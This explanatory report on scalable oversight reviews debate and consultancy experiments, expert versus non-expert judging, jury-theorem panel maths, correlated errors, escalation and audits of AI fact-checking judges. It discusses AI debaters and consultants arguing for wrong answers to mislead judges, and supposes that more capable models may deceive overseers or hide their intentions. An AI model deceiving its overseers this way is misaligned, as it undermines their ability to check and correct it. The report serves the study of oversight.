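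The guidance did not solve this problem because GPT-4 was not good at identifying what needed checking. Experts reviewed its suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly. They thought only 39% of the suggestions, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple protocols, and that expert judges might be less prone to this bias. They also knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol had done better than judges who were simply given a leading model's own answer and the arguments for it. Most people already use chatbots this way, so a new protocol ought to improve on it.

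### How far ahead specialists are

Web access is a poor substitute for specialist knowledge when the questions are hard enough. David Rein and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPQA, a set of 448 biology, physics and chemistry questions that experts wrote to be difficult to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field were right only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, even though they spent more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. It reports that people who had a PhD in the field or were studying for one were right 65% of the time, or 74% after an adjustment for errors identified in retrospect.

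Specialists were thus about twice as accurate as skilled outsiders, but they still got between a quarter and a third of the questions wrong. These errors matter when an overseer uses a specialist to check a strong model. Suppose the specialist is right on 65 of 100 such questions and the model on 90. The model must then be right and the specialist wrong on at least 25 questions, while the reverse can be true of at most 10. An overseer who always sided with the specialist would reduce the number of correct answers from 90 to 65.

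The best-known subset, GPQA Diamond, can't be used to measure how often experts are wrong, because it contains only the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. That selection makes its answer key more trustworthy, and the subset has become a standard test for AI models.

Judges usually have to decide whether a long answer contains a mistake, which is harder to study with multiple-choice questions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of long worked solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and, in most of the collection, marked or described the errors in the others. The researchers then tested AI models, and in several subjects human experts, on judging whether a solution was correct and on identifying the error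 in a flawed one.

A single clinician found the actual error in only 34% of the flawed solutions to a set of deliberately difficult medical exam questions, while the best model found it in 80%. The clinician's F1 score for telling correct solutions from flawed ones was 0.55, and the best model's was 0.94. F1 rewards a judge for approving correct solutions without also approving flawed ones. Approving every solution would have scored 0.44.

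Experts did better in surgery, where three clinicians, deciding by majority, found 85% of the errors and the best model found 82%. A Lojban expert and the best model both found 87%. In law, experts found only 59% and the best model found 82%, although that set was small. In the hardest task, arguments about computer programs reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Human programmers identified the fault in 26% of them and the best model in 40%.

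The medical comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinician, who worked alone and was marked against a key that several clinicians produced together. The researchers also used an AI model to decide whether two descriptions of an error matched, which they acknowledge may have favoured certain styles. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat one expert's approval as proof that an answer is sound. They also show that overseers should ask judges what is wrong with an answer, since someone can reject it for a reason unrelated to the real error.

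### Debates about stories

Debate should help a non-expert more than an ordinary chat does. Four experiments between 2022 and 2024 tested debate with human judges and QuALITY stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), experienced writers argued for each answer and picked out supporting quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to look at this material and the story itself. The quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments did not help further. Because those arguments did not respond to each other, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals. It also allowed five minutes per judgment and kept only the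 better half of 32 candidate judges. The arguments still made no significant difference.

The later experiments hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let judges see only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed were genuine. Their 19 participants took turns debating and judging, and 15 had at least a year's experience of competitive debating. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with AI debaters. They trained 30 annotators from a data-labelling platform and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

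| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | With debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, 2022 | 194 crowdworkers | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with quotations only |
| Two rounds, 2022 | 16 freelancers | Five minutes | 72% | 75% with quotations only |
| Human debaters, 2023 | 19 students and researchers | None | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| GPT-4 debaters, 2023 | Same group | None | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
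| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, 2024 | 21 annotators | None | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no help |

The ranges in the first row come from three groups of questions, which differed in how the researchers picked the wrong answer. The 2023 figures are based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people, and 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4. The 2024 figures for debate and consultancy are based on 953 judgments of 47 questions.

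### Why the results differ

Judges vary in skill. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, workers who did well under one set of conditions tended to do well under the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. The two best judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. Luck may have contributed, since someone with a true accuracy of 84% will get 18 debates in a row right about one time in 23, and these two were the best of 19 judges.

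However, the judges' skill does not easily explain why the later experiments succeeded. Parrish and colleagues selected their judges for accuracy in the two-round experiment and still found no benefit. Khan and colleagues' annotators did at least as well as the students and researchers of the year before. That earlier group benefited from debate when the debaters were human but not when they were GPT-4, so the quality of the debaters must matter as well. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and often repeated quotations it had already used.

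The format of the debate seems to matter less than one might expect. In a 2022 study, adding a second round did not help. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, and that AI judges did best after only one or two rounds.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) came closest to separating the effect of exchanging arguments from the effect of reading both sides. An AI judge read a debate, two separate one-sided cases, or only one case. On easy questions it was right 82.5% of the time with the debate, 82.2% with the two cases and 73.5% with one. On hard questions the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Reading both sides therefore produced nearly all of the debate's improvement over a single case on easy questions, and more than half of it on hard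 ones.

The likely explanation is that the later judges could not see the story, which made every quotation valuable. Judges who can search the story themselves have less need for someone else to find the relevant lines. In the first 2022 experiment, quotations helped but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues similarly found that AI judges did better when they saw only the quotations than when they also read the arguments, because the arguments made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead them. In a survey of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

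Hidden information explains only part of why debate helps judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and adding a critic still improved their scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. An overseer working on problems that can be checked might therefore need only one independent critique, which takes less work than a full debate.

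The experiments also compared debate with different baselines. The 2022 studies used a good selection of quotations. The later ones used consultancy, which is easier to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right about 92% of the time on questions of this kind when it could read the story. A judge who asked it for the answer would probably have done at least as well as the judges who read debates. But that would be safe only if the model were answering honestly, which an overseer often can't assume.

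The successful experiments differed from the unsuccessful ones in their judges, their debaters, the judges' access to the story and the standard of comparison, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. A better experiment would give similar judges the same questions but show the story to only some of them. Within each group, some judges would see only quotations, others would see two separate cases, and others would see a full debate. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with subject experts as judges, which none of these four experiments included.

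### When a non-expert is enough

A non-expert with help can do well when a short piece of evidence would settle the question and the judge can confirm it is genuine. The judges in the 2024 experiment scored 88% without seeing the stories, close to the 89% that people with unlimited reading time had scored on hard QuALITY questions. The warfarin question fits this description once someone has pointed to the warning on the leaflet.

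Confidence can help the overseer decide which verdicts to rely on. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. An expert could then review the discarded questions. The filter worked because people who judged debates were, if anything, too cautious. But in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, judges also became more confident in wrong answers after the research, so the same filter would probably let more errors through.

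The evidence must also be verifiable. Khan and colleagues warn that without confirmed quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They also doubt that the result will carry over easily to scientific questions, where the evidence is spread over a large literature and some of a model's knowledge may be hard to trace to a source.

Experts are worth paying for when the judge has to notice what is missing. Someone without medical training can confirm that every sentence in a chatbot's answer appears on a reputable website and still not realise that the answer depends on the patient's kidney function. Recchia and colleagues' participants seem to have struggled with the law and surgery questions for much the same reason, as they did not know where to look for the evidence against GPT-4's answer. The GPQA results suggest that another ten minutes online would not have helped much.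 The clinician's results show that even a single expert is not enough for the hardest material.

None of these studies compares experts with assisted non-experts on the same questions, so they don't show how much accuracy an overseer would gain by paying for an expert. Practical experience is also limited. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

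Overseers can run a small trial of their own, using test items the AI system has already answered. The most important figure is how many of the system's wrong answers the judges reject. Overall accuracy can hide this, as it did for the two judges of drug advice. A judge who approves every answer will be exactly as accurate as the system.

### Once the experts are outmatched

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to non-experts who direct a model in software development. It measures success by how close they come to what expert supervision would achieve. This measure becomes misleading when the experts can no longer tell good work from bad.

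Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and non-experts approve all 100. If experts notice nine of the mistakes, they will report an error rate of 9%. A later model also makes 10 mistakes, but they are so subtle that the experts notice only two, and the reported error rate falls to 2%. The non-experts' supervision seems to have improved, even though the answers are no better. Experts may already be close to missing this many mistakes in some of the fields that *FindTheFlaws* covers.

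Some questions have answers that don't depend on expert opinion. Programmers can test code by running it, and the A/B tests in Dooskin's study had measurable results even though the practitioners could not predict them. But no simple test will show whether a research plan is wise or whether a model is hiding its intentions, and these are among the questions overseers would most like help with.

When a problem is merely too broad for any one expert, an overseer can combine several who each know part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from experts who can only say that a particular answer is wrong. For example, an expert might be able to rule out one of the three wrong options on a four-option question, with each equally likely to be the one ruled out. If the system's answer is wrong, the expert will rule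 it out one time in three. So if experts rule out the system's answer on 5% of the questions, it is probably wrong on about 15%. The method still needs each expert to be reliable within their own field.

Researchers can also recreate the problem on a smaller scale by having a weak AI model judge a stronger one on questions with reliable known answers. But AI judges are imperfect substitutes for people. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges were right in 76% of debates, compared with 88% for people, and were overconfident, whereas people were underconfident.

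Another approach is to measure how quickly a protocol gets worse as the gap between judge and system grows, and then extrapolate. Engels and colleagues tried this in 2025 with four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate held up best, but every protocol succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

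However, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both found signs that more skilful debaters make judges more accurate, while more skilful consultants make them less accurate. If this pattern continued beyond the level of human experts, debate would become more useful as systems improved. But it might not continue, because a more capable system may deceive people in ways that earlier ones could not. In the 2023 experiment, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 was the consultant arguing for the wrong one, but only 60% of the time when the consultant was a person.

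## How many judges, and how different from one another

An overseer can ask several people about the same item and take the majority answer. How much this improves on a single judge depends on how accurate the judges are and whether they make the same mistakes. A majority vote among five judges who make different mistakes can be more accurate than one among fifteen who make the same ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

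The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and a panel of judges decides by majority vote. Each judge has the same chance of being right, and their errors are independent. If that chance is above 50%, a larger panel is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If the chance is below 50%, a larger panel is less likely to be right, and the overseer would do best to ask only one judge.

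| Competence of each judge | One judge | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 41% | 35% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 98% |

Two judges added to a panel with an odd number of members can change its verdict only if a single vote separates the two sides. In that case, they correct a wrong verdict if both are right and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. Corrections are more common when judges are right more often than wrong.

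An overseer could easily have a panel like the one in the top row of the table without knowing it. A judge who assesses 80% of chatbot answers correctly may assess only 45% correctly when the answers are friendly and well organised but overlook a drug interaction. A panel of 15 such judges would reach the right verdict on those answers about a third of the time, and the overseer couldn't tell this from the judges' good overall scores.

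Voting works better when a question has more than two possible answers, because the wrong votes can split. If five judges are each right 45% of the time, the most popular of two options is right about 41% of the time. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, that rises to about 59%. Doctors making an open-ended diagnosis also choose among many possible answers. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (2023) pooled independent diagnoses of 1,333 cases in groups of up to ten. One of its scoring rules gave a full point to each person's first choice, half a point to the second, and so on. According to MEDICA, a medical trade fair, pooling raised accuracy to 76%, with improvements across specialties and levels of experience.

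An overseer might get some of this benefit by asking judges to name the worst error in an answer instead of asking whether the answer is acceptable. Judges who are guessing will rarely name the same error. This method will not help if all the judges are likely to make the same mistake.

### When weaker judges make a panel worse

Condorcet assumed that the judges were equally good. Suppose instead that an overseer has a pharmacist who is right about drug interactions 90% of the time, and is thinking of adding two pharmacy students. Under majority vote, the students affect the verdict only when both disagree with the pharmacist. That helps if the pharmacist is wrong and both students are right, and hurts if it is the other way round. If P is the pharmacist's competence and p is each student's, adding the students helps only if (1 − P)p² is greater than P(1 − p)². This is the same as:

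(p / (1 − p))² > P / (1 − P)

The pharmacist's odds of being right are 9 to 1, so adding two students improves the panel only if each has odds better than 3 to 1, a competence above 75%. Two students at 80% would raise the panel's accuracy to 93%. Two at 60% would lower it to 79%, although each is better than chance. With four students instead of two, the threshold only falls to about 71%. A panel of independent judges at 60% would need about 40 members to match the pharmacist alone. Giving the pharmacist's vote more weight would avoid the loss, but the overseer must first know how good each judge is.

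Medical data show the same pattern. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study in which Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. They combined these either by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's answer. Groups outperformed their best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate. When accuracy differed too much, the group did worse than its best doctor alone. This was true for groups of different sizes, and whether or not the best doctor was outstanding.

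Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, and many favourable results for panels come from easier ones. For example, *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) found that majority votes of three to nine readers were more accurate than the average reader in the same group. That is useful if the overseer doesn't know who the best reader is. Panels can sometimes pass the harder test too. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that pooling independent readings of mammograms caught more cancers with fewer false alarms than single radiologists did, and outperformed even the best radiologist.

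An overseer who wants judges of similar accuracy should match them by their scores on test items. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024), family doctors' years of experience did not reliably predict their accuracy. Their confidence predicted accuracy when they diagnosed written cases but not when actors played the patients.

### Small panels of good judges

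An overseer with a large pool of judges can rank them by past accuracy and average the estimates of the top few, rather than relying on the single best judge or using everyone. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick tested this method in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), using simulations and 90 existing data sets. They found that five knowledgeable judges were enough for very accurate estimates in a wide range of settings.

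In the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll discusses a long-running survey of professional economists by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. When the researchers picked economists at random, a larger group always gave a better average forecast. But when they ranked the economists by accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average forecast of the top ten was better than that of the whole group, and adding more economists to those ten made it worse.

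Selecting five judges is also safer than selecting one, since a short test can weed out weak judges but rarely identifies the best. If one of the five is mediocre, the other four can usually make up for it.

These results are for numerical estimates, where averaging helps because some people guess too high and others too low. A yes-or-no verdict leaves less room for errors to cancel, so five may not be the right number of judges for a vote.

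### A panel that fell short

Majority votes tend to be less accurate than the jury theorem predicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. With independent errors, the majority verdict of five raters would have been right about 90% of the time, and even that of three raters would have been right 84% of the time.

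Much of this gap could come from differences in how hard the sentences were. Suppose each rater has a 90% chance of being right on two-thirds of the sentences, which are easy, and a 45% chance on the other third, which are misleading. The average rater is then right 75% of the time, about the same as in the study. A panel of five gets 99% of the easy sentences right but only 41% of the misleading ones, or 80% overall. That is very close to the real result, and it does not require the raters to copy each other or share anything beyond being human. Expanding the panel to 15 would lower its accuracy to 78%, because the extra raters would add almost nothing on the easy sentences and would make the majority wrong more often on the misleading ones.

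Ties may account for another part of the gap. Many of the sentences probably had an even number of ratings, and six independent raters who are each right 75% of the time would split three to three on about 13% of items. Jain and colleagues counted every tie as "inaccurate", which is a mistake whenever the sentence was accurate. An odd number of raters prevents ties when there are only two possible verdicts.

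The effect of uneven skill is harder to assess. The researchers screened their raters for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, so some were probably much better than others. This need not make the majority less accurate, because if an overseer assigns raters at random, a mixture of strong and weak ones does about as well on average as a panel of equally skilled raters with the same mean skill. Uneven skill would contribute to the gap if weak raters tended to get the same sentences. The answer key also came from human raters, and any mistakes in it would limit even a perfect panel's score.

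### The effective number of judges

Some items are hard for everyone, but judges can also share errors because they learned the same things or rely on the same source. A simple formula shows how much this costs when an overseer averages numerical ratings, such as safety scores out of 100. If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

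n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. Averaging n ratings divides the variance from independent errors by n, but adding judges does not reduce the variance from errors they share. The n judges are therefore equivalent to n independent judges when the correlation between their errors is 0, and to a single judge when it is 1.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 15 judges | Unlimited judges |
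|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3 between judges, going from 5 judges to 15 triples the cost but adds the equivalent of only 0.6 of an independent judge. In practice, Dooskin's 15 A/B testers were together worth fewer than two independent judges.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes, whose accuracy depends on how the errors cluster as well as on how strongly each pair of judges is correlated. In the example with misleading sentences, larger panels did worse, which the formula never predicts.

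Correlated errors also raise the standard that weaker judges have to meet. Adding two students who are each 80% accurate would raise accuracy from the pharmacist's 90% to 93% if their errors were independent. If the students' errors correlated with each other at 0.3, perhaps because they had taken the same course, the panel's accuracy would be only 89%, because the students would too often outvote the pharmacist with the same mistake.

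Judges who differ from one another can be more accurate as a group even if each is less accurate individually. Suppose three specialists rate answers with a typical error of 10 points each, and their errors correlate at 0.5. The average of their ratings has a typical error of about 8.2 points. If three people from different professions had a typical error of 12 points each and a correlation of 0.1, their average would have a typical error of about 7.6 points. But if each of them had a typical error of 14 points, the specialists' average would be more accurate.

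An overseer can estimate the correlation between judges' errors from test items. If two judges each get 20% of 200 items wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 8 items. If both are wrong on 24, the correlation is 0.5, and hiring both is hardly better than hiring one. A short test gives an imprecise estimate of this correlation, as it does of accuracy. The test must also include items that tend to mislead people, or the judges will look more independent than they are.

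The first few extra judges usually bring most of the benefit. The Behavioural Insights Team simulated panels of different sizes by combining reviewers of job candidates. When the best candidate was reasonably far ahead of the next, a single reviewer picked the wrong one 16% of the time, compared with 6% for three reviewers and 1% for five. Soll finds that going from one person to two improves an average as much as going from 10 to 50. An overseer who already has five judges will often gain more from replacing one with somebody who makes different mistakes than from adding five more of the same kind.

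### Shared training and shared beliefs

A crowd of any size can be wrong when its members share an error. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes an audience who guessed how many Roman emperors there had been. The answer was 134, but the average guess was 19.5. Stafford suggests that people relied on the famous emperors they could remember. Somebody in the audience probably knew roughly the right number, but one good guess barely changes an average of thousands.

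Shared professional training can also give judges the same gaps in knowledge. Three pharmacists who learned from the same textbook will share its omissions, and their common training may make them more confident in each other's answers. A nurse who runs a clinic for patients on blood thinners has probably learned about the same risks from different cases. The nurse might be a better third judge than another pharmacist, if the nurse is nearly as accurate on test items.

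People find this hard to act on. In ongoing research with Larrick and Bruce Mei, Soll asked participants to imagine owning a retail company and receiving forecasts of its value from four consultants. Participants who saw only the consultants' specialisms preferred a diverse group. Those who saw only the forecasts trusted consultants more if they gave similar answers. An overseer could make the same mistake by recruiting a varied panel and then treating its disagreements as a sign of poor quality.

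Judges can also differ in what they already believe about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, before and after either a debate between two AI systems or a consultancy with a single system. The researchers checked the answers against scientific papers.

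| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

The two groups of judges were surprisingly close in accuracy before they heard any arguments. A broadly correct view of the pandemic seems to have helped little with specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Someone who strongly believes in masks could easily get that claim wrong.

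An overseer assembling a mixed panel would want judges with similar accuracy and opposed beliefs. However, Rahman and colleagues report results for each group but not for panels that combine them, so the gain from a mixed panel is unknown. If three judges were each right 70% of the time after a debate, their majority would be right 78% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70% if they all failed on the same claims. Opposed beliefs about COVID-19 make identical errors less likely, but the same badly worded claim or persuasive debater may have misled both groups.

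### Shared advice, open and secret

Even a carefully mixed panel can make correlated errors if all its members consult the same AI system, because one persuasive false argument could mislead most of them at once. In some consultancies, the AI system argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Judges gave up the right answer in about half of these sessions (61% for mainstream judges and 39% for sceptics). Debate seems safer in this respect. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 9% of all debate sessions, compared with 23% of all consultancies.

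The overseer can introduce shared errors too. In a study by Soll, Larrick and Jessica Reif, 40% of participants seeking a second opinion on the height of a building chose a question that included their own estimate. Similarly, an overseer who asks every judge "our model rated this answer safe, do you agree?" can bias the whole panel toward the model's rating.

Secret use of AI is worse, because the overseer still believes that the judges are independent. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and one said it happened "all the time". Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.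 It is unclear how many contractors use AI without being caught.

Suppose three judges on a panel of five secretly put every item into the same chatbot and copy its answer. That answer then wins every majority vote, whatever the two honest judges think. If the chatbot is related to the model under evaluation, it may have the same blind spots, in which case the panel will approve mistakes it is supposed to catch.

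Ordinary test items may not reveal which judges are copying an AI's answers. In the fact-checking study, the AI system working alone was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human majority, so a rater who copied it would have looked like one of the best in the pool. An overseer selecting on accuracy would have kept the copiers and dismissed some honest raters. A better check is to run the test items through popular chatbots and look for judges who repeat their unusual mistakes. Twenty such matches would be hard to explain by chance, whereas judges may reach the same correct answers independently.

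The contractors who check other people's work for OpenAI look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion. An internal document that Cox obtained tells them to consider the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to use AI detection tools, which it describes as unreliable. These signs wouldn't help much when a judge only has to click on the better of two answers.

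Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. It would make a difference on a small panel. If five judges are each right 75% of the time and one starts answering at random, the panel's accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, the same as if it had lost two judges. If that judge instead deliberately reverses each verdict, accuracy falls to 79%. When only one person rates each item, no other judge can outvote a bad rating.

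### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two human judges for AI systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate.

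The rule does not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for this category of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not change the human oversight duties.

Requiring both people to confirm a match is stricter than a majority vote, so it accepts fewer false matches but also rejects more true ones. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. That tradeoff is sensible when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest.

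The benefit shrinks if the checkers make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, they would both confirm 12% of the false matches, three times as many as independent checkers. A correlation that high is quite possible, since both look at the same two photographs and know that the system has reported a match. Verifying separately prevents one person from following the other, but it does not make them see the faces differently. Article 14 sets no minimum score for competence and does not require the two people to differ in training or method. An organisation could test its checkers on pairs of photographs with known answers, then choose two accurate people who are rarely fooled by the same faces.

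## Sending each item to the right judge

Suppose a pharmacist and a dermatologist check a medical chatbot's answers, half about drug interactions and half about rashes. The pharmacist is right 90% of the time on interactions and 55% on rashes, while the dermatologist is right 60% of the time on interactions and 90% on rashes. If both check every answer and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 44% of the answers, and the overseer won't know which of them to believe. Sending each answer only to the matching specialist costs half as much and gives 90% accuracy.

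Routing by topic is easy because anyone can tell a question about a rash from one about a drug. Predicting which answers contain a subtle mistake is much harder, so the overseer needs some easy-to-check sign that an item should go to a better judge.

### Escalating disagreements

Disagreement between judges is one such sign. Suppose two non-experts, each right 75% of the time, judge every item separately, and an expert who is right 95% of the time sees only the items on which they disagree. If the non-experts' errors are independent, both are right on 56.25% of items and both are wrong on 6.25%. They disagree on the other 37.5%, which go to the expert. Overall accuracy is 0.5625 + 0.375 × 0.95, or about 92%.

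That is only three points below the accuracy the expert would achieve by judging every item. If an expert's verdict costs ten times as much as a non-expert's, escalation costs 5.75 units per item instead of 10. The accuracy estimate assumes the expert does as well on the disputed items as on the rest, which may be optimistic. If the expert is right on only 85% of the disputed items, overall accuracy falls to 88%.

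The expert never sees the 6.25% of items on which both non-experts are wrong, and correlated errors enlarge that share:

| Correlation between non-experts' errors | Both wrong | Sent to the expert | Accuracy with escalation | Majority of five non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 38% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 26% | 87% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 19% | 83% | 77% |

The last column uses a beta-binomial model, in which errors are correlated because some items are harder than others. Escalation loses less accuracy than a larger panel of non-experts, but its accuracy still falls by nearly nine points as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5. The expert's workload also halves, so an overseer who tracked only the disagreement rate and spending would mistakenly think that the non-experts were improving.

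### Auditing the agreements

The remedy is to send the expert a random sample of the items the non-experts agreed on. If the non-experts' errors are independent, 10% of the agreed verdicts are wrong (6.25 out of 62.5). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 19% are wrong.

The expert makes mistakes too, so the overseer has to correct for them. If a share w of the agreed verdicts is wrong, the expert will correctly reject 0.95w of all the agreed verdicts and mistakenly reject 0.05(1 − w), for a total of 0.05 + 0.9w. If the expert rejects 14% of the sample, the implied true error rate is 10%. With a sample of 100, the plausible range for that rate is about 4% to 19%. With 400, it narrows to between 7% and 14%. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks out suspicious-looking items may find more mistakes but can't tell how common they are.

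Two readers can agree and both be wrong, as breast cancer screening in Norway shows. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a consensus meeting considers the women whom either of them flags. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screenings. Only one radiologist had flagged 697 of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, so escalation was clearly worthwhile. But another 911 cancers came to light between screenings. Both radiologists had cleared 735 of those women, so the consensus meeting had no chance to catch any mistakes among them. Not all 735 were mistakes, since some of the tumours had probably not been visible at the time.

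### Letting an AI judge keep the items it is sure about

An AI judge's uncertainty is another sign that an item needs a person. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this in the fact-checking study where the human majority was less accurate than the jury theorem predicts. For the AI judge, they trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on demonstrations written by people. It split each of the 1,918 sentences into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned to a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

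The AI judge was more accurate than the human majority overall (87.7% against 80.6%), but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower (60.5% against 71.3%). Using the human majority's verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI judge's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI judge gave alone.

The AI judge was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, so it made roughly 125 confident mistakes that no person would have reviewed. Even if human judges had been right on all of the other 280 sentences, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. An overseer using this method needs to audit a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts, for the same reason they need to audit cases where two non-experts agree.

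The gain may also be slightly smaller on new material, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold and measured accuracy on the same sentences. Those sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and people might outperform a current AI judge on fewer items.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then asked whether the AI judge could help people with the very sentences it was unsure about. They gave nine groups different parts of its output and a tenth group no help, with about 72 people in each. These are the results for individual judges on the 280 low-confidence sentences:

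| What people saw | When the AI judge was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% is a rough figure calculated from the other two numbers in its row. People who saw everything did best when the AI judge was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall performance.

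Routing makes this over-reliance more harmful. People see only the sentences that are difficult for the AI judge, so the verdict they see is wrong about 40% of the time, and a fluent explanation may hide the errors. If they see only quotations, they have to reach a conclusion themselves. The quotations can also be useful even when the AI judge has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Showing people the AI judge's confidence did not prevent over-reliance, and neither did offering them double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, even though all the assisted groups had read warnings that the output could be misleading. Showing two opposing write-ups, as in a one-round debate, did prevent over-reliance, but accuracy was no better than with no help. Those judges had at least twice as much to read as anyone else, and may have given up on reading it.

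To get enough verdicts for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the version with search results and quotations on a larger group. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice could explain some of this improvement, since people from earlier rounds were allowed to take part again.

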